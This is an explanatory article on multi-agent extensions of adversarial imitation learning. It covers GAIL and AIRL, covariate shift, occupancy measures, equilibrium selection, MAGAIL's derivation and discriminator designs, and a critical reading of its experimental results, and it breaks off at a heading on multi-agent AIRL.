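# Multi-agent adversarial imitation learning: how the extensions of GAIL and AIRL behave and where they are unstable

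## What are GAIL and AIRL, and what changes with several agents?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded examples, called demonstrations. The expert is whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations, such as a human driver, a planning algorithm or another trained network. The learner is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a stretch of road.

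The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward after each step and adjusts its policy to collect more. Someone has to write the reward function, which is often the hard part. If the function leaves out something that matters, the program may learn behaviour nobody wanted. Demonstrations offer a way to avoid this problem. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) separate two uses for them: reproducing how the expert acts, and inferring a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

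Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) aims to imitate an expert's behaviour, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2017) aims to recover the expert's reward function. Both train a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell expert behaviour from learner behaviour, while the learner trains to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The original versions of both methods handle a single agent.

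### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning (BC), which fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning. Each demonstrated state is an input, and the expert's action in that state is its label. The usual loss is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the expert's action. Training requires no interaction with an environment, and the optimisation tends to be stable.

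A cloned policy can run into problems when it is deployed, because its own actions now determine which states come next. Suppose a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the lane. The expert kept to the middle, so the demonstrations contain few examples of a car near the edge, and the policy's choices there are little better than guesses. A bad guess takes the car further out, where there are even fewer examples. This drift into states that the demonstrations do not cover is called covariate shift.

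*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on the damage. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's own states, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic in T because a mistake can happen at any step and spoil all the steps after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, whereas 100 unrelated predictions would produce 0.1 errors on average. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so the bound can't be improved in general.

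Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. The excess cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows linearly with T. But u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, and the advantage then disappears. DAgger also needs an expert who can answer questions during training, which GAIL and AIRL assume is unavailable.

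More recent theory gives stronger guarantees for BC. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed BC with the log loss, assuming that the policy class contains the expert's policy. For a deterministic expert and a policy that applies the same rule at every step, they proved that the gap in total reward between the expert and the learned policy grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task lasts, the bound does not depend on length. For experts who randomise, quadratic growth remains unavoidable in general. Continuous control, where actions are quantities such as steering angles or joint torques, is harder. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites results showing that errors there can compound exponentially, and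 that changing the learning procedure alone does not prevent this. At least on discrete tasks, BC is therefore a stronger competitor than the quadratic bound suggests, which matters when judging papers that report beating it.

### The occupancy measure

Cloning compares learner and expert only in states the expert visited. A stricter comparison also looks at where each of them goes. The occupancy measure of a policy does this by recording how often the policy visits each pair of state s and action a, with later steps counting for less:

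ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(the state is s and the action is a at step t)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a pair that is certain to occur at the first step and never occurs again has an occupancy of 0.1. If it instead occurs once, ten steps later, its occupancy is about 0.035. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1, so ρ is a probability distribution. Some papers leave this factor out, which changes nothing below because only ratios matter.

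Matching the occupancy measure ρ is a useful target for two reasons. First, a policy's expected reward is the average of the reward function over ρ, up to a constant. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward under every reward function that depends on state and action, including the expert's own unstated one. Second, ρ determines the policy, because dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of a in s. As Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) stress in *Matching Multiple Experts*, this division works only in states the policy visits. That limitation does little harm with one agent, since a learner that matches the expert exactly never enters the other states, but with several agents, another agent's behaviour may lead there.

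Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived occupancy-measure matching from inverse reinforcement learning. The standard procedure was to infer a reward function from the demonstrations, train a policy on it, compare the policy with the demonstrations, and repeat, which required a full run of reinforcement learning in every round. They proved that if nothing restricts the choice of reward function, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the two occupancy measures match at each state-action pair. One can therefore train a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without a full run of reinforcement learning in every round.

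Exact matching is impractical because a finite set of demonstrations omits most of the state-action pairs in any large environment, and the learner would have to avoid every omitted pair, even the sensible ones. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the exact constraint with a smooth measure of distance between the two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate from samples.

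### GAIL

That classifier is the discriminator D. Papers differ on whether a high D indicates the expert or the learner. Ho and Ermon train D to be high for the learner and use log D as a cost. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) uses both conventions, with D high for the expert in its background section and high for the learner in its own objective. From here on, D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert, and formulas from papers with the other convention are rewritten with D and 1 − D swapped.

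GAIL then looks for a policy π and a discriminator D that solve

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The first two terms measure how well the classifier separates the two sources. Training adjusts D to increase them and π to reduce them. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and the weight λ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks.

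Training alternates between the two players:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator by a gradient step so that it better separates these pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)) and improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning.

The cycle then repeats with fresh recordings. Because the estimated gradient is noisy, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation in the third step, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function changes every round. GAIL also needs an environment, or a simulator of one, in which the learner can act.

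What the discriminator converges to, if the policy holds still for long enough, takes two lines to work out. Take a single pair that the expert visits with frequency p and the learner with frequency q. Its contribution to the objective is p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and hence

D = p / (p + q)

Rearranged, D/(1 − D) = p/q. The discriminator is in effect an estimator of how much more often the expert visits a pair than the learner does. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, accordingly divide adversarial imitation into two jobs, estimating this ratio and converting it into a reward. GAIL and AIRL convert it differently:

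- GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), which equals log(1 + p/q).
- AIRL's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(p/q).

Suppose the expert visits a pair with frequency 0.08 and the learner visits it with frequency 0.05. The best discriminator outputs 0.08/0.13, or about 0.615. With natural logarithms, GAIL's reward for the pair is 0.96 and AIRL's is 0.47. The table also shows the rewards when the frequencies are equal and when they are swapped.

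| Expert's frequency | Learner's frequency | D | GAIL's reward | AIRL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.615 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.385 | 0.49 | −0.47 |

Both formulas rank the three cases in the same order, so both push the learner towards pairs it visits too rarely. But GAIL's reward is always positive, even for pairs the learner already overuses, while AIRL's changes sign where the frequencies agree. This difference affects how training behaves.

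In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run, against BC and two older algorithms that also train a policy by interaction. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, whatever the dataset size. On the humanoid task it matched the expert at every size, while BC never passed 60 per cent. BC caught up on several of the other tasks once it had enough data, and on one, reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Although GAIL usually needed few demonstrations, it used about as many steps in the environment as training the expert by reinforcement learning had taken.

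### AIRL

If GAIL succeeds completely, the learner visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does, so D is 0.5 for every pair and the reward is 0.69 everywhere. This constant reward contains no information about what the expert was trying to do. The trained policy can imitate the expert, but the reward cannot be used to train a new policy when the road layout or the vehicle changes.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by fixing the internal form of the discriminator:

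D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The quantity π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to the action. It is known, so the algorithm simply fills it in and trains only the function f. Substituting this form into AIRL's reward gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

Added up along a trajectory, the right-hand side is the total of f plus a bonus for randomness. The policy step is therefore ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f in the place of the reward. (In their background section Fu and colleagues print a trajectory-level version of the reward with the opposite sign. Their algorithm and their proofs use the one given here.)

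At the end of training, AIRL's discriminator also outputs 0.5 everywhere. This requires exp(f) to equal the policy's probability, which by then matches the expert's, so f = log π_expert(a|s). If an expert driver brakes at an amber light nine times in ten and accelerates otherwise, D is 0.5 for both actions, as in GAIL, but f is −0.11 for braking and −2.30 for accelerating. The discriminator accounts for the learner's policy through the known term π(a|s), so f retains the preference for braking.

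This f is still hard to reuse in a different environment. Fu and colleagues show that it equals the advantage of an action, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage combines the immediate reward with the later effects of the action in one particular environment. An older result shows that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged, because the additions cancel along a trajectory except for a term for the starting state. Demonstrations from one environment therefore cannot, in general, distinguish the true reward from any of these "shaped" versions. If the environment changes, a shaped reward that suited the old transitions can favour the wrong action.

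AIRL deals with this by splitting f in two:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to be the reward, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's long-run value, each up to a constant. The proof requires that the true reward and g depend only on the state, that transitions are deterministic, and that every pair of states is linked by a chain in which each state shares a possible predecessor with the next. A driver who dislikes hard braking in itself violates the first condition, because the driver's reward depends on the action as well as the state.

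The experiments showed that AIRL's state-only reward could transfer to a changed body, but that it could also make imitation worse when nothing changed. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 on the altered body, while GAIL's policy, carried over unchanged, scored −58.8. The recovered reward was good enough to produce a new, crawling gait, though it fell well short of the true reward, which produced a policy that scored 315.5. On tasks with no such change, the two methods were close, and AIRL's readable reward did not make it consistently better at imitation: GAIL was ahead on the ordinary ant (1358.7 against 1238.6) and AIRL on a running "half-cheetah" (1839.8 against 1642.8). The state-only restriction that makes transfer possible cut AIRL's half-cheetah score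 to 891.9, below the 988.4 scored by random actions.

### Several agents at once

A Markov game is the standard model of several agents acting in the same environment. In each state s, all agents act simultaneously, with each agent i choosing an action aᵢ from its own policy πᵢ. The next state depends on s and all the actions, and each agent receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). With one agent, this reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning and of everything above. The rewards may be identical, as for robots carrying a plank together, or directly opposed, as in a pursuit. In traffic they partly conflict, because all the drivers want to avoid a crash but each would like the gap in the next lane.

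From the position of any one agent, the others are part of the environment. With two agents, the chance that agent 1 reaches state s′ after choosing a₁ is

P₁(s′|s, a₁) = the sum over a₂ of π₂(a₂|s) × P(s′|s, a₁, a₂)

P₁ changes when agent 2 updates its policy, even if the physics stays the same. For example, a merging car might find a gap nine times in ten beside a courteous neighbour, but only four times in ten after the neighbour's next round of training. Whatever the merging car had learned about the value of merging is then out of date. This change in one agent's learning problem, caused by the other agents' learning, is called non-stationarity. The formula also shows that P₁ is random whenever agent 2 randomises, even if P is deterministic. Treating agent 2 as part of the environment then violates one of AIRL's conditions for recovering a reward.

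In adversarial imitation, the discriminator's updates change the reward from round to round even with one agent. With several agents, the partners' updates also change the transitions. They change the learner's frequencies in the table above too, because an agent's occupancy measure depends on which states come up, and hence on everyone's policies. If a change in a partner's policy raises the learner's frequency for some state-action pair from 0.05 to 0.08, and the expert's frequency is 0.05, AIRL's reward for that pair falls from 0 to −0.47 even though the learner's own policy has not changed.

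The second difficulty concerns what the experts were doing in the first place. A single expert, on the usual assumption, maximises a reward. In a game the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the rest, so the definition of good behaviour has to be a joint one. A policy is a best response if, with the others' policies held fixed, no alternative earns that agent more. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every policy is a best response to the others:

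Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

Vᵢ is agent i's expected discounted reward, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everybody except i.

A game can have several equilibria, and some may be better than others. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets a reward of 2 if both keep left and 1 if both keep right. If they choose different sides, they block each other and get 0. Both keeping left is an equilibrium. Both keeping right is also an equilibrium, even though it is worse for both drivers, because a driver who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. In a third equilibrium, each driver independently keeps left with probability 1/3. Either side then gives an expected reward of 2/3, so neither driver can gain by changing, and they block each other in 4/9 of their meetings.

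Even exact knowledge of the rewards does not determine a single set of optimal policies. Suppose the demonstrations come from drivers who keep right, which is an equilibrium even though it earns half of what keeping left would. An algorithm could infer the payoffs 2, 1 and 0 perfectly and train two new agents on them, and both agents might learn to keep left. They would have solved the game correctly but failed to imitate the drivers. The agents could also settle on opposite sides, in which case each policy belongs to some equilibrium but together they earn zero.

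In single-agent problems, adding a small entropy bonus is the standard way to break ties between optimal policies. Any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal, so the bonus selects the most random one, which is unique. A mixture of equilibria, however, need not be an equilibrium. Averaging the keep-left and keep-right policies gives two drivers who each toss a fair coin and earn 0.75, and either could raise that to 1 by always keeping left. Song and colleagues define the solution of a game as the equilibrium with the highest entropy. On the narrow road, this is the third equilibrium, which is the worst one and which the demonstrators never played. They recognise that the solution may not be unique, but their theorem connecting multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning with occupancy matching assumes that it is.

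Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to Nash equilibrium for a different reason. It assumes that agents never choose an inferior action, but real demonstrators often do. Their method therefore uses a noisier notion of equilibrium, in which agents sometimes choose inferior actions.

Demonstrations show which equilibrium the experts were playing, at least in the states that came up. A method that matches the experts' joint behaviour directly, as GAIL would if it treated all the agents as one, can use this information without solving the game. Bergerault and colleagues evaluate the matched behaviour by its Nash gap, the most that any single agent could gain by deviating from it.

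## How does multi-agent GAIL work, and how well did it do when introduced?

Multi-agent GAIL (MAGAIL), which Song and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one policy per agent from recordings of several experts acting together. In outline, it is a modest change to GAIL. All the learners act in the same environment, and each earns reward for behaviour that a discriminator attributes to the expert in its role. Justifying the method is harder, because each expert's best policy depends on what the other experts do.

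### From equilibrium to occupancy matching

The derivation assumes that the experts are in a Nash equilibrium, and it begins by writing equilibrium as an optimisation problem with constraints. Give every agent i and state s a number vᵢ(s), an estimate of the discounted reward agent i will collect from s onwards. Then define, for each action,

qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = the expected value of rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + γvᵢ(s′), when the other agents follow their policies

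The constraints require vᵢ(s) ≥ qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for every agent, state and action. The problem is to minimise the sum, over agents and states, of vᵢ(s) minus the average of qᵢ(s, aᵢ) under agent i's policy. Under the constraints this sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Next, Song and colleagues set vᵢ to the true value of the current policies. The total is then zero for any policies, so only the constraints can distinguish an equilibrium from other policies. If a constraint is violated, some agent could gain by changing one action. Song and colleagues then extend the constraints to cover sequences of t actions.

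A Lagrangian folds constraints into the objective by giving each one a weight and adding up the weighted violations. To test whether policies π* are an equilibrium against some alternative π, Song and colleagues weight each path by its probability when agent i follows πᵢ and everybody else stays with π*. As t grows, the weighted total approaches

the sum over i of [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π*)]

Each term is what agent i would gain by switching to πᵢ alone, so at a Nash equilibrium no term is positive. (Their t-step theorem is too strong as printed, because it applies to every single path, and a lucky path can beat the average even at an equilibrium. The weighted total averages over paths and avoids the problem.)

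The two drivers on the narrow road earn 2 each if both keep left, 1 each if both keep right and 0 if they block each other. If the experts keep right and the alternative is to keep left, a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. The two drivers' changes add up to −2, so the experts' behavior scores better than the alternative. If the comparison switched both drivers at once, each would gain 1 and the experts would look irrational. Changing one agent at a time allows the true payoffs to explain experts who are stuck in the worse equilibrium.

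Song and colleagues define multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning as the search for rewards that make this margin as favourable to the experts as possible. Writing E for the experts' policies and E₋ᵢ for those of every expert except i, the search is to

maximise over r: the sum over i of Vᵢ(E) − max over π of the sum over i of [Vᵢ(πᵢ, E₋ᵢ) + βHᵢ(πᵢ)] − ψ(r)

Hᵢ is the entropy of agent i's policy, β is the weight on that entropy, and ψ is a penalty that discourages some reward functions. With one agent and β = 1, this is Ho and Ermon's formula. The Lagrangian motivates this definition but does not imply it, since a different set of weights would have given a different margin. Yu and colleagues likewise say that MAGAIL depends on a specific choice of Lagrange multipliers.

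In the term for agent i, everybody else is an expert with a fixed policy. Agent i therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem, free of non-stationarity, and Ho and Ermon's result applies to it. Inferring the rewards and then solving the game under them gives the policies that

minimise over π: the sum over i of [d(ρ(πᵢ, E₋ᵢ), ρ(E)) − βHᵢ(πᵢ)]

Here ρ is the occupancy measure over states and joint actions, and d is a mismatch measure that depends on ψ. Each agent should behave so that, if it replaced its expert among the other experts, the group's behaviour would look the same.

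The theorem assumes that the game has a unique equilibrium, which the narrow road lacks, and that ψ is a sum of separate penalties, one for each agent. If the inferred rewards on the narrow road were the true payoffs, solving the game would select the highest-entropy equilibrium, whereas matching agent by agent, with no entropy bonus, would return two drivers who keep right. The second result is better for imitation, so the matching objective is still sensible when the theorem doesn't hold. But the matched policies may then differ from the solution of the game defined by the inferred rewards.

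### Learners in place of expert partners

Measuring ρ(πᵢ, E₋ᵢ) for the matching objective would require agent i to act alongside the real experts, but only recordings of them are available. MAGAIL instead runs all the learners together and compares ρ(π₁, …, πₙ) with ρ(E).

Song and colleagues prove that this substitution does not change the solution. With GAIL's choice of penalty, d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence up to a shift and a scale, and it reaches its minimum only when the two distributions are identical. The experts' policies make them identical in both versions, so they minimise both. The proof requires β = 0. An agent's entropy depends on which states it reaches, which depends on whether its partners are experts or learners, so with the entropy bonus included the two versions would optimise different quantities.

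Bergerault and colleagues point out that matching the experts' occupancy measure does not determine the policies in unvisited states, so the minimiser may differ from the experts there. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, constructed a game in which a difference in such a state gives one agent an incentive to deviate that grows linearly with the length of the game.

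The proposition also doesn't establish that training will reach the minimum, and the substitution can make the minimum harder to reach. Suppose the expert drivers always keep right, while each learner does so one time in ten. Suppose also that the discriminator is optimal and sees both drivers' choices, and that the reward is GAIL's log(1 + p/q), where p and q are the experts' and learners' frequencies for a pair of choices.

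- Beside an expert, learner 1 produces the pair (right, right) in a tenth of its meetings. Keeping right earns it log(1 + 1/0.1), or 2.40, every time.
- Beside learner 2, the same pair comes up in a hundredth of meetings. It earns 4.62, but nine times in ten learner 2 keeps left, the drivers block each other and the reward is zero. Keeping right earns 0.46 on average.

Keeping left earns nothing in either case, so the reward still favours keeping right. But this incentive is about five times weaker on average, and it depends on what the partner does. It disappears if both learners always keep left, because a learner who switches alone produces a pair of choices that the experts never made, which also earns zero. Neither learner then has a reason to switch, although the objective is far from its minimum.

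Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, worked out the correction that would undo the substitution. Each sample from the learners' joint runs receives the weight

α = ρ(πᵢ, E₋ᵢ) / ρ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

This is how much more often the sample would occur beside experts than beside learners. In the example, (right, right) gets a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10, and a meeting in which learner 1 keeps right and learner 2 keeps left gets a weight of zero. Such ratios are hard to estimate, and large weights make the gradients noisy. Liu and colleagues therefore fixed α at 1 in their own algorithm, which leaves out the correction, and they report no significant effect on performance. The correct weight approaches 1 as the learners come to resemble the experts, so the substitution should matter most early in training. Song and colleagues started MAGAIL from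 policies pretrained by BC to reduce exploration. This probably also reduced the mismatch, since the learners' first partners already behaved somewhat like experts.

### The training loop

With D high for the expert, MAGAIL's objective is

min over π₁, …, πₙ, max over D₁, …, Dₙ: the sum over i of {E_experts[log Dᵢ(s, aᵢ)] + E_learners[log(1 − Dᵢ(s, aᵢ))]}

Each round has the same three stages as in GAIL. First, all the current policies run together to produce one batch of steps, 1,000 in most of the experiments. Each agent's discriminator then trains on this batch and an equal number of demonstrated steps. Finally, each agent's policy trains to increase the rewards it gets from its own discriminator.

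The objective implies the same reward as in GAIL, −log(1 − Dᵢ). Yu and colleagues, who later ran MAGAIL as a baseline, use log Dᵢ, which ranks steps in the same order but is never positive. All the policy updates in a round use the same batch, so each learner adapts to partners whose policies are about to change.

For the policy updates, Song and colleagues developed an algorithm called multi-agent actor-critic with Kronecker factors (MACK). An actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow, and makes an action more likely if the outcome beats the prediction. In MACK the margin by which it does so, called the advantage, is

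Aᵢ = discounted rewards over the next k steps + γᵏVᵢ(s₍ₜ₊ₖ₎, a₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(sₜ, a₋ᵢ)

The critic Vᵢ takes the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ as an input, so agent i gets less credit for a partner's good move. This makes the gradients less noisy, but the partners' policies still change from round to round. The critic is used only in training, and afterwards each policy acts on its own agent's observations. The Kronecker factors approximate the matrix that scales each gradient step, which reduces computation.

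MAGAIL's results are harder to interpret because its optimiser, MACK, was also new. A conference reviewer objected that the gains might come from MACK instead of the discriminators, and asked for a run with trust region policy optimisation, as in the original GAIL, and a comparison with an established multi-agent algorithm. The proceedings version by Song and colleagues includes neither. Another reviewer noted that self-interested agents learning separately might jump between equilibria, and the proceedings version still assumes that there is only one.

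### Three discriminators and the beliefs behind them

The discriminator's output serves as the reward, so restricting the discriminator builds in an assumption about the agents' rewards. Song and colleagues propose three discriminator designs.

The centralised discriminator suits agents that cooperate fully, since it assumes they all have the same reward function. A single classifier scores the observations and actions of the whole group, which is close to running GAIL on all the agents as if they were a single agent. The example above, where two learners who always kept left had no reason to change, used this kind of discriminator.

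The decentralised design makes no assumption about how the agents' rewards relate to one another. Each agent has its own discriminator, which receives only that agent's observations and actions. On the narrow road, learner 1 would then earn 2.40 for keeping right, whatever learner 2 did. However, separate discriminators can miss a failure to coordinate. For example, the expert drivers might keep left in half of their meetings and right in the other half, always agreeing on the side through a signal that the recordings leave out. Two learners who each tossed a coin to choose a side would match each expert's individual record perfectly but block each other half the time. A centralised discriminator could detect this, but MAGAIL's policies still could not reproduce the experts' agreement, because they choose actions independently given the state. Liu and colleagues criticise MAGAIL for assuming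 this independence.

The zero-sum design is for two agents with opposite rewards. It relies on a property of equilibrium in such games. Let v be agent 1's expected reward:

v(expert 1, learner 2) ≥ v(expert 1, expert 2) ≥ v(learner 1, expert 2)

Expert 1 does at least as well against an imperfect opponent as against expert 2, and no replacement for expert 1 can do better against expert 2. The discriminator stands in for v, and training raises its output when expert 1 plays an imperfect opponent and lowers it when a replacement for expert 1 plays expert 2. Because the two rewards are tied together, the penalty ψ no longer splits into one part per agent, and the matching theorem does not cover this case. The experts are not available to play against the learners, so Song and colleagues give the discriminator recorded expert trajectories paired with learner trajectories. A recorded expert cannot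 react to the learner it is paired with, so these pairs only approximate the matches in the inequality.

### Cooperative tasks

Most of the original experiments used particle environments, simple simulated worlds in which a few agents move among landmarks. Two tasks were cooperative. In cooperative communication, a speaker that cannot move knows which of three landmarks is the goal and has to direct a listener to it. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to spread out over three landmarks. Starting positions were random in every episode.

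The experts were synthetic. A formula defined the expert policy in the cooperative tasks, and in the competitive ones Song and colleagues trained experts with MACK on the true rewards. The tests therefore don't show how MAGAIL copes with the mistakes and differences in style found in human demonstrations. The learners received between 100 and 400 demonstrations of 50 steps each, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

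The experiments compared MAGAIL with two baselines. The first was behavioral cloning (BC). The second trained each agent in turn with single-agent GAIL while cloned policies controlled its partners, then combined the trained policies. Of everything tested, this second baseline is closest to what the theory describes, except that clones replace the expert partners.

| Method | Navigation: 100 demonstrations | 200 | 400 | Communication: 100 demonstrations | 200 | 400 |
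|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | −56.82 | −43.10 | −25.83 | −21.25 | −13.25 | −10.00 |
| GAIL, one agent at a time | −55.01 | −39.21 | −18.76 | −20.28 | −11.06 | −9.44 |
| Decentralised MAGAIL | −50.00 | −25.61 | −15.55 | −18.68 | −8.06 | −7.34 |
| Centralised MAGAIL | −46.66 | −23.10 | −15.30 | −15.65 | −7.11 | −7.09 |

The expert scored −13.50 in navigation and −6.22 in communication, and random actions scored −128.13 and −62.49.

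In the communication task, centralised MAGAIL scored 0.98 with 200 demonstrations, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. Song and colleagues describe this as expert-level performance and say that BC "fails to come close" even with 400 demonstrations. That slightly overstates the gap, since BC scored 0.93 with 400. MAGAIL's advantage was clearer in navigation, where it scored 0.92 with 200 demonstrations and BC scored 0.74 with the same number. In both tasks, MAGAIL did better with 200 demonstrations than BC did with 400. However, MAGAIL also trained by interacting with the environment, which BC never does, so it needed fewer demonstrations but more simulation.

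Training one agent at a time did better than BC but worse than MAGAIL at every dataset size. That baseline avoids non-stationarity because each agent learns beside cloned partners that never change. In these small tasks, then, learning together helped more than having stable partners, probably because the clones were poor substitutes for experts and the separately trained agents had never interacted before the test.

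Centralised MAGAIL beat the decentralised version in all eight comparisons (four dataset sizes on two tasks), but mostly by small margins. In navigation with 400 demonstrations, the difference was 0.25, while the standard deviation of scores across episodes was about 7.

### Competitive tasks

In Keep-Away, one agent tries to reach a target landmark, and an adversary tries to keep it away without knowing which landmark is the target. In Predator-Prey, three slower adversaries chase a faster agent around obstacles. The learners had 100 demonstrations. Since a policy's score depends on its opponent, Song and colleagues always put a BC policy on one side and varied the method on the other. Every figure in the table is the agent's reward, so a good agent raises it and a good adversary lowers it.

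| Method tested | Keep-Away: as agent | Keep-Away: as adversary | Predator-Prey: as agent | Predator-Prey: as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 24.22 | 24.22 | −93.20 | −93.20 |
| GAIL, one agent at a time | 26.22 | 24.04 | −90.55 | −93.71 |
| Centralised MAGAIL | 26.61 | 23.28 | −91.36 | −93.75 |
| Decentralised MAGAIL | 28.73 | 23.56 | −85.00 | −95.22 |
| Zero-sum MAGAIL | 27.80 | 23.19 | −89.40 | −95.48 |

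The decentralised version produced the best agents in both games, and the zero-sum version the best adversaries. Song and colleagues conclude that choosing a suitable prior belief about the rewards is important for good performance, but the results support this only weakly. The largest gap in Keep-Away is between 24.22 for BC and 28.73 for decentralised MAGAIL. The standard deviations over 100 episodes are 21.1 and 18.3, so if the episodes are independent, each average has a standard error of about 2, and the gap of 4.5 is only 1.6 times its own standard error. The largest gap in Predator-Prey is about 1.1 times its standard error, and the gaps between adversaries are even smaller relative to their standard errors. In the cooperative tasks, by contrast, MAGAIL's lead over BC in navigation with 200 demonstrations is about ten standard errors.

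A cloned opponent may play badly because of covariate shift, so beating it by a few points is a modest achievement. MAGAIL's policies never played against an expert or an opponent trained to exploit them.

### Carrying a plank over rough ground

The last experiment tested imitation in a changed environment. Several two-legged walkers carry a long plank forward together. The experts demonstrated on flat ground with heavy weights, while the learners walked over bumps with lighter weights, where copying the experts' movements tends to use too much force. Song and colleagues gave the learners ten demonstrations. BC failed in 39.8 per cent of attempts and centralised MAGAIL in 26.2 per cent, with average rewards of 1.26 and 26.57 respectively. In most failures the plank fell or bounced off, since a lighter plank has less friction and accelerates more.

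MAGAIL trained on the bumpy ground, whereas BC learned only from recordings made on flat ground. Some of the improvement must come from that training, and the experiment included no other method that trained on the bumpy ground for comparison. The result still illustrates an advantage of learning by interaction, which is that when the experts' exact movements no longer work, the learner can look for others that keep its behaviour close to theirs.

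### More agents

The original particle tasks had at most four agents. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) tested their own implementation of MAGAIL with up to 16. They started from random policies instead of behaviour-cloned ones and ran every setting ten times. On three of the original tasks, with two or three agents, they found almost no difference between centralised and decentralised discriminators. Song and colleagues had found a small lead for the centralised design, which Jeon, Barde and colleagues attribute to differences in the MACK implementation and the demonstrations.

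The two designs performed differently in a larger task called Rover Tower, which has 8, 12 or 16 agents. Half of them are towers that cannot move, and each tower has to direct one rover to a destination by sending it messages. Decentralised discriminators needed far less interaction with the environment than centralised ones. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to noisier training of the centralised discriminator, whose input grows with the number of agents because it includes every agent's observations and actions.

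A group can learn to coordinate even when each discriminator is given data from only one agent. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this works because the critics receive every agent's actions during training and the demonstrations record what all the experts did at the same moment. Such critics scale poorly to large groups. MACK gives each agent its own critic, which takes every agent's observations and actions as input, so the number of parameters grows faster than the number of agents. MAGAIL also learned more slowly as the group grew from 8 agents to 16, even with decentralised discriminators.

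## How does multi-agent AIRL work, and does it recover the agents' rewards?

Once imitation succeeds, MAGAIL's discriminators, like GAIL's, contain no information about the experts' rewards. Multi-agent AIRL (MA-AIRL), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, aims to recover each agent's reward function as well as its policy. It gives each agent an AIRL discriminator whose formula includes the learner's own action probability. Justifying this design requires a model of how a group of experts chooses actions given their rewards, and Nash equilibrium is a poor model for this purpose.

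### Experts who make mistakes

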